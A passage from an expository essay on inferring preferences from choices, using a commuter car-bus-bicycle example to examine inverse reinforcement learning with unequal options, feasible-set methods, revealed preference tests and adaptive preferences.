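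Sorting also reduces how much outside information the learner needs, because it can collect data on what a sample of each type can afford or reach instead of collecting it for everyone. For example, if most people who never drive own a car, a lack of cars cannot be the main reason they take the bus.

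## When people differ in ability

A commuter who owns a car may be unable to drive it well, or at all. So a system that learns from people's choices may infer the wrong values, even with data on what everyone owns and can afford. As before, someone without a licence lacks the option of driving, and a nervous new driver can drive, but with worse results. A third kind of commuter drives well and prefers the car, but often takes the bus or cycles without thinking.

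### Three models of a weak driver

Suppose they all value an ordinary car trip at 2, a bus trip at 1 and cycling at 0, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow. We then have to change the softmax model in a different way for each kind of weak driver.

| Commuter | Change to the model | Car | Bus | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able driver | none ($\lambda=1$) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| No licence | driving is missing from her feasible set | 0% | 73% | 27% |
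| Nervous driver | her car trips turn out 1.5 worse on average | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| Careless commuter | $\lambda=2$ | 51% | 31% | 19% |

Driving lessons could bring the second and third rows up to 67 per cent, but they would not help the careless commuter. Different outcomes can even make it easier to learn a shared reward, because known differences in transition probabilities sometimes reveal it.

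Suppose a learner knows these rewards, assumes that everyone can drive, and estimates only how careless each person is. The commuter without a licence gets an average reward of 0.73 from her trips, while someone choosing among the three options at random would get 1. No value of $\lambda$ makes a softmax chooser do worse than random, so the learner's best estimate is that she chooses at random, even though she is exactly as careful as the commuter who can drive.

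The result is worse if the learner also has to infer the shared reward. With equal numbers of mornings from the able driver and the commuter without a licence, the best fit gives driving a value approaching minus infinity and treats the able driver as choosing at random. This is because people with fewer options are easier to predict. Compared with random guessing, a correct model of the commuter without a licence raises the log-likelihood by 0.52 per morning, while a correct model of the able driver raises it by only 0.27. The right answer would fit better only with almost twice as many mornings from the able driver as from the commuter.

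In the gridworlds of Freedman and colleagues, the robot held the error rate fixed, so a missing option could distort only the inferred preferences. If the learner also estimates the error rate, that estimate can be wrong too, and an error in either estimate can lead to an error in the other. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) reports that wrong assumptions about expertise led to wrong estimates of preferences, and vice versa.

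*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each person two parameters: her precision $\beta_i$, which is her $1/\lambda$, and a personal deviation from the shared reward, which represents her misjudging what is good. When the learner updates the shared reward, it weights each person's records in proportion to her precision. This weighting makes sense if imprecise people are careless, but someone with few options can look very precise.

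The deviations create another ambiguity. The learner can add any amount to the shared reward, subtract it from everyone's deviation, and fit the data equally well. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that their method will recover the true reward, and they penalise large deviations to choose among the fits. If the learner fixes both precisions at 1, a light penalty on squared deviations puts the shared value of driving halfway between the able driver's fitted value and the very low fitted value for the commuter without a licence. This is the same error as averaging the two types' values, which the last section described.

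Beliaev and Pedarsani's method helps when people really do make mistakes. They prove that ordinary IRL on pooled data can only match the average demonstrator, and in gridworlds their method did 30 per cent better than that on average. However, they generated these demonstrators from the method's own model, and every demonstrator could take every action.

A single error rate per person may also be too simple. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) lets a person's expertise vary with the situation, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) fits separate parameters to demonstrations that people gave while attending to different things. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats each person's record as a mixture of a good way of behaving and a bad one, which are the same for everyone. An expert has to judge at least one action to establish which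 is the good one, because the records alone are not enough. If the expert judges driving to be good, someone who doesn't drive because they have no licence appears to have no expertise.

### Declaring how far each person falls short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses upper limits instead of error rates. For each demonstrator, someone declares a limit on how far she falls short of the best possible behaviour. The learner keeps every reward that is consistent with all the declared limits.

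Let $\mu_k$ be the occupancy measure of person $k$, the share of her discounted time that she spends on each action in each state. Her shortfall under a reward $r$ is

$$\text{SubOpt}(r,\mu_k)=\max_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\sum_{s,a}\mu_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

where $\mathcal M$ contains every possible occupancy measure. If her declared limit is $\epsilon_k$, the learner keeps the set

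$$\mathcal R(\mathcal D)=\bigcap_k\big\{r:\ \text{SubOpt}(r,\mu_k)\le\epsilon_k\big\}$$

Rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1 over all states and actions, which gives the shortfalls a fixed scale.

In the bus-or-car example, where driving is worth 2 and the bus 0, the rescaled rewards are 1 and 0. A car owner who drives on 88 per cent of mornings falls short by 0.12. Someone who can only take the bus falls short by 1, the maximum. The method compares everyone with the same best behaviour, even if it was not available to them, so a missing option adds to a person's shortfall just as an error does.

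Let $g$ be the reward for driving minus the reward for the bus. The owner's declaration of 0.12 rules out any $g$ below −0.14, since driving would then lose her more reward than her declaration allows. The bus rider's declaration rules out any $g$ above her $\epsilon$. If her $\epsilon$ is correctly set at 1, her declaration rules out nothing, and the learner can narrow $g$ only to between −0.14 and 1.

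### What another demonstrator adds

Each new person adds a constraint, so the set of rewards can only shrink or stay the same. The shrinkage theorem gives a condition under which it must shrink. Let $Z$ be the number of state-action pairs that appear in the records so far, and let $\alpha$ be the share of her time that the new person spends outside them. The set becomes strictly smaller if her declared shortfall satisfies

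$$\epsilon'<\frac{\alpha}{Z}$$

The proof uses a reward that assigns $1/Z$ to everything seen so far and zero to anything else. This reward fits all the earlier people perfectly, but the new person loses $\alpha/Z$ under it. If she is known to lose less than that, the learner can discard this reward.

For example, suppose the records contain only bus and bicycle trips, so $Z$ is 2, and the new person is the able driver who drives on 67 per cent of mornings. The threshold is then 0.33. If the car, bus and bicycle are worth 2, 1 and 0 before rescaling, her true shortfall is 0.14, which is below the threshold, so an accurate declaration shrinks the set. A person who does nothing new can never meet this condition, but her declaration may still shrink the set. A declaration shrinks the set exactly when the declared shortfall is smaller than the person's largest shortfall under any remaining reward.

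The two recovery guarantees limit the *gap*, which is the largest shortfall that the truly best behaviour, $\mu^\star$, has under any reward still in the set. Nobody in the data needs to follow $\mu^\star$. If the gap is zero, $\mu^\star$ is optimal under every remaining reward. Both guarantees assume that the declarations have not excluded any reward the learner is trying to recover.

According to the first guarantee,

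$$\text{gap}\ \le\ \min\big(\lVert\mu-\mu^\star\rVert_1+\epsilon\big)$$

where the minimum is over all mixtures of the demonstrators, and $\epsilon$ is the same mixture of their declared shortfalls. This is useful if somebody, or some blend of people, is already close to the best. The car owner's behaviour is 0.24 away from always driving, so the gap is at most $0.24+0.12=0.36$. The actual gap is 0.14.

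The second guarantee can hold even if no one is close to the best. It requires that for each seriously wrong reward $\tilde r$, meaning one under which $\mu^\star$ falls short by more than $\delta$, the data include a person whose behavior lets the learner rule it out. There must be some correct reward $r'$ under which her shortfall is within $\delta$ of its declared limit. Changing the reward from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ must also raise the value of $\mu^\star$ by more than it raises the value of her behavior. Her shortfall under $\tilde r$ then exceeds the limit, so the learner discards $\tilde r$. If the learner can discard every seriously wrong reward this way, the gap is at most $\delta$.

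A group of mediocre people can therefore reveal the best behaviour if each is good at something different. But their declared shortfalls need to be nearly exact, because a shortfall set too low can rule out the true values, and one set too high rules out nothing.

### When pooled estimates keep a constant error

Proposition 3.9 compares this approach with two estimators that fit one reward to everybody's data. For each estimator, the researchers construct datasets in which the first guarantee makes the gap arbitrarily small, while that estimator's error stays above a fixed amount.

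The maximum-entropy estimator is the softmax fit with an error rate for each person that the learner sets in advance. It can go wrong in a case much like the commuter example, where one person almost always takes the better of two actions and several others always take the worse one, the bus. If everyone has a precision of 1, two bus riders are enough to make the estimate favour the bus by 0.69, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. Giving the bus riders a tenth of that precision makes the estimate more robust, but 13 of them are still enough to make it favour the bus by at least 0.5. The feasible-set method avoids this because the bus riders' declared shortfall of 1 removes all their influence.

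The other estimator learns from rankings of demonstrators. In its counterexample, one person always takes the only action worth anything, two people usually take a worthless second action, and a fourth person always takes a worthless third action. The estimator receives only three comparisons, which rank each of the first three people above the fourth. It gives the entire reward to the second action because two of the three comparisons favour it. This counterexample is less convincing because it omits the comparisons that rank the best person above the two in the middle. With those two comparisons added, the same estimator gives the entire reward to the correct action.

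### Portals and arithmetic tools

The researchers tested the method on boards of 400 squares with 20 portals, each of which moves the agent to another square. Demonstrators who did not know about a portal took the best route that ignored it. Because their only limitation was missing knowledge, this is a fair test of the problem described above. In one version, each demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, until the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far the truly best behaviour falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

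| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 person | With 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the version shown in the last two rows, nobody knew more than a twentieth of the portals. The feasible-set method still recovered most of what they knew collectively, while the maximum-entropy learner hardly improved.

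A second experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to answer arithmetic questions by calling five tools, such as "add" and "divide", and each of five demonstrators could use only one. The researchers checked how often the learned score was higher for a fully correct answer than for one with a single wrong tool. With the feasible-set method, the rate rose from 64 per cent with one demonstrator to 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

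Part of that difference may come from how the researchers marked missing skills. Demonstrators wrote "unknown" for any tool they lacked. The feasible-set learner also received a deliberately bad baseline in which every tool was "unknown", so it could learn directly that "unknown" was bad. By contrast, when a commuter without a car takes the bus, the record doesn't show that she would have preferred something else.

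### Who can declare a shortfall

In both experiments, the researchers declared the same shortfall, 0.1, for every demonstrator. Suppose a council also declared 0.1 for the bus rider, perhaps because she seems a sensible person who makes few mistakes. The learner would conclude that $g$ is at most 0.1, when it is actually 1. It would mistake her lack of a car for evidence that the car is hardly better than the bus.

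The learner would get no warning of the mistake, because the basic set is never empty, however wrong the declarations are. It always contains any reward that is equal for every action, since such a reward makes all behaviour equally good and so satisfies any declaration.

To declare the right figure, the council would need to know how much better off the bus rider would be with a car, which is what it wanted the learner to estimate. This objection is serious when the shortfall comes from a missing option, but weaker when there is an outside measure of skill, such as racing drivers' lap times. The learner could also compare the bus rider's behaviour with the best available to her without a car, but it would then need a record of her limits.

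The paper accepts that shortfalls may be unknown and suggests tuning them, starting with generous values and lowering them while checking performance on validation data. For commuters, this could make matters worse if the validation data come from the same people. Lowering the value for the bus riders favours rewards under which taking the bus is nearly the best choice, and data from their later mornings will seem to confirm those rewards.

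Correct declarations are not always enough either, because the learner still has to pick one reward from the set. The paper's rule picks the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline, which has to be substantially worse than the demonstrators. The paper suggests random behaviour if there is no natural baseline. When half the commuters have no car, commuters overall drive on an average of 44 per cent of mornings, while a random chooser would drive on 50 per cent. The rule therefore picks the lowest remaining value of $g$, −0.14, and ranks the bus above the car. Random choice is an unsuitable baseline here because it is better than what the average commuter can manage.

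### Adding imperfect people to one optimal expert

The task is easier if one demonstrator is known to be optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, again with a known limit on how far everyone else falls short. The optimal expert shows which actions are best but not by how much. If she always drives, driving may be slightly or vastly better than taking the bus. If a neighbour takes the bus and is known to lose little by it, the difference must be small.

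Poiani and colleagues prove that an action's disadvantage is at most the declared limit on the neighbour's total loss divided by the expected discounted number of times she takes that action. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a lifetime of mornings counts as 10, and she takes the bus on half of them. If her total loss is at most 1, a bus trip can be at most $1/(10\times0.5)=0.2$ worse than driving. Observing her adds no information if she behaves exactly like the expert, or if the declared limit on her loss is so loose that any behaviour would meet it.

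Getting the extra information requires more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed can grow in inverse proportion to the smallest probability with which the imperfect people take their actions. Their method, which samples every state and action equally often, is close to the best possible when the imperfect people are nearly optimal, which is also when they narrow the set most.

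For commuters, the able driver could serve as the optimal expert, if the council knows that nothing limits her. The council would still find it just as hard to declare the bus rider's shortfall. Setting it too low would make the car's advantage over the bus look too small, though it would not reverse their ranking, which the expert already determines. A council deciding how much to spend on a car-sharing scheme needs to know the size of that advantage.

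### Ignoring what the learner cannot copy

Roboticists face a related problem when a robot learns from a person or machine with a different body, because the best behaviour for the demonstrator may not be best for the robot (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (Cao and Sadigh, 2021) gives the example of three cars that must reach the same goal around an obstacle. One can turn freely, one only at right angles, and one not at all. The cars have the same reward but different best paths.

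Cao and Sadigh had the robot try to reproduce each demonstration and gave less weight to those it could not follow closely. Their method needed an accurate model of which action produces which movement. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, replaced that model with reinforcement learning, which trains the robot to follow each demonstration as closely as its body allows. The further the trained robot still is from a demonstration, the less weight that demonstration gets. In one test, an arm with three working joints had to put a book on a shelf, and 43 of the 48 demonstrations came from an arm with seven. The arm succeeded more often with this weighting than with any of the three other methods tested.

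The newest version needs neither a model of the robot nor separate practice runs. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) train a network to reconstruct movements the robot has made while learning. If the network reconstructs a demonstrated movement badly, that movement is unlike anything the robot has done, so it gets a low weight. As the robot gains experience, more demonstrations become usable. In a simple simulation with slow and fast demonstrations of the same path, the average weight on the slow, feasible ones rose from 0.14 to 0.92 during training, while the weight on the fast ones reached only 0.14. On a real four-legged robot that had to pick up an object, the method succeeded in 70 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 10 to 30 per cent for two alternatives.

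These methods solve the problem of what to copy by comparing what the demonstrator did with what the learner can do. They don't account for what else the demonstrator could have done. A program advising someone who can travel only by bus or bicycle can sensibly ignore other people's car trips. But suppose it advises someone with a car, and most of its records come from people without one. Every bus trip is feasible for the car owner and gets full weight, so the program learns to recommend the bus. Cao, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle demonstrations that are feasible but not optimal for the learner, which they expect especially when the demonstrator is more restricted than the learner.

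A learner that discards behavior it cannot copy also loses evidence about what the demonstrator wanted. The three-jointed arm cannot copy the seven-jointed arm's path around the books, but the path still shows that the aim is to reach the empty part of the shelf without knocking anything over. IRL can use that path if the learner infers the reward with a model of the demonstrator's body, then plans with its own. For commuters, this approach still needs the shared-taste assumption.

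## Whether people with different options share the same tastes

Many of the corrections so far rely on the shared-taste assumption, because they estimate the value of driving from car owners and apply it to everyone. Economists can test this assumption without using the softmax rule or any other formula for choice, but the test is least informative about the people with the fewest options.

### Afriat's theorem

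The test comes from *revealed preference* theory, which uses only what people bought and what else they could have afforded. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she must like the first at least as much as the second. If the second was cheaper, she must like the first strictly more, because she could have bought the second plus a little more. This reasoning assumes that she always wants more and spends her whole budget.

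Let $p_i$ be the prices that person $i$ faces and $x_i$ the quantities she buys, so that $p_i\cdot x_j$ is what person $j$'s basket would have cost her. A *preference cycle* is a chain of people in which each could have afforded the next one's basket, the last could have afforded the first one's, and at least one of them would have had money left over. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a single utility function (a reward attached to baskets) can explain all the purchases if and only if they contain no such cycle. This is also equivalent to finding numbers $U_i$ and $\lambda_i$ such that, for every pair of people,

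$$U_j\le U_i+\lambda_i\,p_i\cdot(x_j-x_i),\qquad \lambda_i>0$$

Here $U_i$ is the utility of person $i$'s basket, and $\lambda_i$ is the shadow price of her budget, meaning how much her utility would rise if she had another pound to spend. A computer can check these inequalities quickly because they are linear in the unknowns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the theorem as a form of IRL and uses it to infer the objective of an adversary's radar. Many utility functions fit any record that satisfies the inequalities, so the method recovers a set of them.

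Afriat's theorem was about one consumer who shops repeatedly. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) explains that if each basket comes from a different person instead, the same calculation tests whether they all have the same tastes.

### A pair that fails and a pair that passes

Suppose two commuters each spend £10 a week on travel. The first pays £1 for a bus trip and £2 for a trip in a shared car, and takes 2 bus trips and 4 car trips. The second pays £2 for the bus and £1 for the car, and takes 4 bus trips and 2 car trips.

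Each person could have bought the other's trips for £8. The first therefore strictly prefers 2 bus trips and 4 car trips to 4 bus trips and 2 car trips, and the second has the opposite strict preference. No single utility function fits both of them, so they don't share the same tastes.

Now suppose the first person takes 4 bus trips and 3 car trips, and the second takes 3 bus trips and 4 car trips. Neither could afford the other's trips, which would have cost them £11, so neither has turned down the other's choice. If $b$ is the number of bus trips and $c$ is the number of car trips, one utility function that fits both people is the smaller of $b+2c$ and $2b+c$.

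Different tastes would explain these two commuters' purchases just as well. The first may spend 40 per cent of her travel money on the bus whatever the prices, and the second may spend 60 per cent of his. If every trip cost £1, she would take 4 bus trips and 6 car trips, and he would take 6 bus trips and 4 car trips. Passing the test means only that the purchases don't rule out a shared utility function.

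The test is also easy to pass. If both people divided their £10 at random, with every division equally likely, they would contradict each other only one time in nine. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that, for a fixed number of observations, the share of possible choices that pass approaches one exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided relative prices keep varying enough. In their simulations, with price variation like that in American grocery data, over 95 per cent of possible choices passed once there were 11 goods for 10 observations, or 20 goods for 50 observations.

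Researchers can make the test more demanding by assuming that tastes within one group of goods, such as transport, don't depend on purchases in other groups. With 24 goods and 10 observations, almost every possible set of choices passes without this assumption. Dividing the goods into six groups of four cuts the share that passes to at most 7 per cent. But purchases may then fail the test even though people share the same tastes, because their tastes in one group depend on what they buy in another.

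Two people with the same tastes will occasionally fail the test by mistake, because someone who follows the softmax rule sometimes picks a worse option. Economists therefore measure how much of their budgets people would have to be wasting to explain the failure. For the pair who fail, this is 20 per cent, since each could have bought the other's trips for £8 instead of spending £10.

When goods come in whole units, people with the same tastes can make choices that appear contradictory. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) gives an example in which purchases contain a cycle even though one increasing utility function explains them. Suppose two people each have £3 for a single trip. One takes the car for £3 when the bus costs £2, and the other takes the bus for £3 when the car costs £2. Their choices appear to contradict each other, but they may have the same tastes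 if both are indifferent between the car and the bus and a spare pound would buy nothing. This explanation doesn't apply to the pair who fail with £10, because the £2 they would have saved was enough for another trip.

### Why differences in income cannot refute shared tastes

People who face the same prices can never fail the test, whatever their incomes and whatever they buy. Crawford and Tian's version of the condition makes the reason clear. Let $m_i$ be person $i$'s income and $w_j^k$ the share of person $j$'s budget that goes on good $k$. Person $i$ could have afforded $j$'s basket if

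$$\sum_k\frac{p_i^k/m_i}{p_j^k/m_j}\,w_j^k\le 1$$

If everyone pays the same prices, every fraction in the sum equals $m_j/m_i$. The budget shares add up to one, so the condition reduces to $m_j\le m_i$, whatever $j$ bought. In a preference cycle, each person's income would have to be at least as high as the next person's, and one would have to be strictly higher. The first person's income would then have to be higher than itself, so no such cycle can occur.

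The utility function $u(x)=p\cdot x$, which is the cost of a basket, fits all of these people's purchases. It treats any two baskets that cost the same as equally good. People may not actually have these preferences, but their purchases can't rule them out. A stricter version of the test doesn't allow such ties, so it would show that two people have different tastes if they had the same income and prices but bought different things. It still couldn't detect different tastes in anyone whose income differed from everyone else's.

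So in a city where everyone pays the same fares, no pattern of spending by rich and poor commuters can refute the claim that they want the same things. The softmax rule allows the stronger test described earlier, but it adds an assumption about how people choose. Without such an assumption, the learner needs people who face different relative prices to test the claim.

Choices can be even less informative when people lack some options. A commuter who can only take the bus has not turned anything down, so her choices are consistent with anyone's tastes. A commuter who can take the bus or cycle could show different tastes from a car owner, for instance if she always cycles and he always takes the bus. But if he always drives, he has picked something she couldn't, and their choices are consistent with shared tastes whatever she does.

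### How many kinds of taste a population needs

When prices do vary, large samples tend to fail the test. Crawford and De Rock report that Gross (1995) applied it to the 1976 wave of an American household survey and concluded that people did not share one utility function. This isn't surprising, because one person with unusual tastes is enough to make a whole sample fail, even if everyone else has the same tastes.

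Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, therefore asked how many utility functions it takes to explain everybody's purchases. They look for the smallest number of groups into which the sample can be divided so that the purchases within each group contain no cycle. Checking every possible division would take too long, so they calculate an upper and a lower bound on that number. Any division that works gives an upper bound. A simple way to find such a division is to take people one at a time, add each to the first group where her purchases create no cycle, and start a new group if there is none. A set of people gives a lower bound if the purchases of any two of them form a cycle, because each person in the set then needs a separate group.

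In survey data with 500 observations, Crawford and Pendakur found that four or five types of taste were enough to explain every choice perfectly. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to pool demonstrators, since as many as 500 types could have been needed. But four or five is the smallest number that fits the data, and people may have more tastes than that. If everyone had faced the same prices, one type would have been enough to explain their choices, however much their tastes differed.

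*What Types are There?* (Cosaert, 2019) treats the search as a colouring problem. Each person is a dot, and a line joins any two people who directly contradict each other. The dots are then coloured so that no line joins two of the same colour. The fewest colours needed is the fewest types needed to separate all the contradicting pairs. Separating these pairs removes every cycle when there are two goods, but with more goods, three or more people can form a cycle even though no two of them contradict each other.

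Longer cycles can matter a lot. Seror (2025), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, studied the grocery purchases of 480 American households in 379 categories over 26 months. When compared only with each other, two households were consistent 99 per cent of the time. When Seror repeatedly sampled their purchases and sorted the whole population into consistent groups, two households ended up in the same group only 37 per cent of the time on average. Comparing owners and non-owners two at a time could therefore make their tastes look much more alike than they are. However, the 37 per cent figure describes the population and is weak evidence about any particular pair, because the sorting rule affects which households end up together.

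These counts don't show whether tastes differ between people with different options or only within each group. Cherchye, Saelens and Tuncer offer a way to find out in *From unobserved to observed preference heterogeneity*. They count the types needed within each group, add up the counts, and divide the total by the number needed for the whole sample. Suppose commuters as a whole need two types. If car owners need one and people without cars need one, the ratio is 1, and car ownership accounts for all the detected difference in taste. A learner should then not attribute the owners' tastes to people without cars. If each group needs both types, the ratio is 2, and ownership accounts for none of the difference. Smaller groups tend to need fewer types because they contain fewer people, so Cherchye and colleagues also suggest a test that randomly reshuffles the grouping characteristic, here car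 ownership, among people.

All of this requires accurate records of what each person could afford. Quah and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Price Heterogeneity as a source of Heterogenous Demand*, consider an analyst who records how much people spend on each good but only an average of the prices they pay. If the actual prices only have to match the recorded average, one shared utility function can explain any data. If the spread of prices around the average must also stay the same over time, shared tastes with different prices explain exactly the same data as different tastes with equal prices.

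The pair who failed the test show how this can happen. The first spent £2 on the bus and £8 on the car, and the second did the opposite. If someone recorded their prices the wrong way round, the first really took 1 bus trip and 8 car trips, and the second took 8 bus trips and 1 car trip. Each bought mostly what was cheap, and neither could have afforded the other's trips. Real records contain subtler errors, because the price of a car trip omits the walk to the parking space and the price of a bus trip omits the wait.

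### When wanting an option leads to having it

People with different options can have different tastes, because people who want something make an effort to get it. Someone who loves driving saves for a car, and someone who doesn't may never bother to buy one, which may be why some of the richest households have no car.

Suppose half of commuters value driving at 2 and would drive on 88 per cent of mornings if they had a car, while the other half value it at 0 and would drive on 50 per cent. In the keener half, 80 per cent have a car, compared with 20 per cent in the other half. Car owners then drive on 80 per cent of mornings on average. A learner that assumes shared tastes predicts that people without cars would also drive on 80 per cent of mornings if they had one, but they would drive on only 58 per cent.

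Selection of this kind makes the correction overstate how much people want what they lack. Ignoring their limits understates it, because the pooled records show driving on only 40 per cent of mornings. In this example, the corrected prediction is 23 percentage points too high and the uncorrected one is 17 too low, so the correction makes the prediction worse. If 70 per cent of keen drivers and 30 per cent of the others had cars, the right answer would be 61 per cent. The corrected learner would predict 77 and the uncorrected one 38, so correcting would be better.

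These records don't show which case the learner is in. It could drop the shared-taste assumption and report the wide bounds described earlier, which allow any link between options and tastes. Selection can also have the opposite effect. If people mainly buy cars because they live far from a bus stop, owners may enjoy driving less than people without cars.

### When lacking an option changes what people want

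The options people have can also shape their tastes. The philosopher Jon Elster called the resulting tastes *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The book is named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox changes its mind unintentionally, and only because the grapes are out of reach.

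People who have been poor for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wanting what they cannot have. The economist Amartya Sen therefore thought that people's satisfaction was a poor guide to how well off they are. He cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of widowers but hardly any widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so Sen doubted that they were healthier. The survey recorded what people said about their health, not what they chose, but the same resignation could affect choices.

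Suppose a commuter would value driving at 2 if she had always had a car, but values it at 0 after twenty years without one. A learner that assumes she shares car owners' taste predicts that she would drive on 88 per cent of mornings as soon as she got a car, but she would drive on only 50 per cent. As with selection, the correction overstates what she wants now. But if her taste for driving recovers once she has a car, even a perfect measurement of what she wants today understates what she will want later. Knowing exactly which options she had cannot remove this second error, because going without a car has changed the reward itself. Deprivation can also make people want something more, which reverses both errors.

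A single survey can't distinguish adaptation from selection, because in both cases owners like driving more than people without cars do. The difference appears only after people gain access to cars. If selection is the cause, new owners will keep driving less than the old ones, but if adaptation is the cause and it is reversible, they will gradually catch up. Giving cars to people at random would help separate the two.

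The learner can formally keep the assumption that people share the same tastes by including each person's history in the state. Everyone then has the same reward function, but the reward for driving depends on how long the person has had a car. The learner still needs data from recent owners, because neither long-standing owners nor people without cars can show what driving is worth on the first morning after twenty years without a car.

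Revealed preference theory has no standard solution either. Crawford and De Rock discuss models in which people judge what they get against a reference point, which may depend on what they are used to. In 2013 they knew of no version of Afriat's theorem for these models, and expected one to be hard to find because nobody observes the reference point.

### Whether to correct at all

People who favour correction argue that a learner that ignores the limits on people's options will mistake deprivation for preference. In the bus-or-car example, the pooled estimate ranks the bus first although everyone prefers the car. A council that relies on this estimate will not fund a car-sharing scheme, so the same people will keep taking the bus, and next year's records will seem to confirm that they like it. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly objected to judging policies by how far they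 satisfy people's existing desires, because an unjust policy can pass that test when its victims have stopped objecting to it.

Opponents reply that the correction replaces one unfounded claim with another. The commuter who can only take the bus gives no evidence of how much she values driving, so the value attributed to her is based entirely on people who are better off. She may dislike traffic or enjoy the company on the bus. And if the council dismisses whatever she says to the contrary as adaptation, nothing she could say or do would count against its view of her.

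The best answer to this is that leaving the choices uncorrected also attributes values to her. It treats her as someone who had a car and chose not to drive it, which the council knows is false. It is also easier to correct the mistake of supposing that she wants to drive, because she can decline and the council will learn from her refusal. If the council wrongly supposes that she doesn't, she never gets the chance to correct it.

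The opponents' best answer is that the council doesn't have to impute her taste for driving. It can treat that taste as unknown, ask her about it, or offer her a trial. A mistaken offer also does harm, because the money for a car-sharing scheme could have paid for more frequent buses, and her choices may show clearly that she would use those.

The opponents are right that the learner should not present a value borrowed from owners as her own. But that doesn't justify the uncorrected estimate, which is wrong about what she could have chosen, whatever her tastes are. When predicting how much people would drive, observing those who gain access can settle whether to assume the owners' taste for driving or a weaker one.

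Deciding what would be good for her is harder, because her tastes before and after getting a car may conflict, and her behaviour can't show which should count. A preference can be sound even if it formed by adapting to circumstances. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds give up the wish, and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum distinguished this from resignation to an injustice by using a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and moving about freely. A learner couldn't infer such a list from commuters' trips, because the list is a moral judgement.

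A learner can at least report which estimates come from a person's own choices and which it has assumed from other people's. For example, it can tell a commuter who can take the bus or cycle that, based on her own choices, she values the bus at 1 more than the bicycle, and that it has assumed she values the car at 2 more because car owners do. She can then object to the second figure.

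## What happened when people's options were changed or measured

Researchers can better tell whether someone's behaviour reflects her tastes or her limited options if they change those options or find records of what they were. They have done this with money, schools, housing and food. In several cases, limited options explained behaviour that looked like a taste, but differences in what people eat seem to have little to do with which shops they can reach.

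### How a shortage of cash can look like impatience

Economists often measure patience by offering people a smaller payment now or a larger one later. Someone who gives up a lot to be paid sooner may care little about the future, or she may just need the money. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* gives the example of a drought, after which people may need money for food right away and so look impatient even if their preferences haven't changed.

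Suppose a commuter has £20 to spend this week and £40 next week, and can neither borrow nor save. She cares about both weeks equally, and spending $c$ pounds in a week is worth $\ln c$ to her, so one more pound is worth about $1/c$. An extra pound is then worth $1/20$ this week and $1/40$ next week, which are the shadow prices of her two weekly budgets. She would therefore take £1 now over anything less than £2 next week, which reveals only the ratio of these prices. A learner that ignores her budgets infers that she cares about next week only half as much as this week.

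Being able to borrow can hide impatience. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, describe two people who each earn 3 in both of two periods and can borrow without interest. One cares about the periods equally and spends 3 in each. The other cares half as much about the second period as the first, so she borrows 1 and spends 4, then 2. An extra unit is then worth $1/4$ to her in the first period and $1/2\times1/2=1/4$ in the second. Both people would therefore wait for any later payment larger than the earlier one, so their choices in the experiment don't show which of them is more impatient.

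In general, someone who has planned her spending well satisfies

$$\frac{u'(c_0)}{\gamma\,u'(c_1)}=R'(s)$$

Here $u'(c)$ is the value of one more unit of spending, $\gamma$ is her discount factor, and $R'(s)$ is what she gets back later for saving one more unit when her savings are $s$. The left side is her *exchange rate*, the amount of later money that is worth as much to her as one unit now. Experiments with small payments measure this rate. They measure $\gamma$ directly only if people ignore their finances outside the experiment, an assumption economists call *narrow bracketing*.

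### Weekly choices in Mali

Dean and Sautmann tested that assumption with 1,013 poor households in Bamako, Mali. In each of three consecutive weeks, the head of each household chose several times between an amount from 50 to 400 CFA francs that day and 300 francs (about 60 US cents) a week later. The researchers paid out one randomly selected choice per visit. They also recorded each household's income, spending and misfortunes, such as illness or theft.

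Different financial situations lead to different predictions about the exchange rate.

| Household's situation | After extra income | After an unexpected expense | When savings are higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its outside finances | no change | no change | no change |
| Can borrow and save freely at one interest rate | no change | no change | no change |
| Cannot borrow or save at all | falls | rises | no change |
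| Can borrow and save, but on worse terms the more it does | falls | rises | falls |

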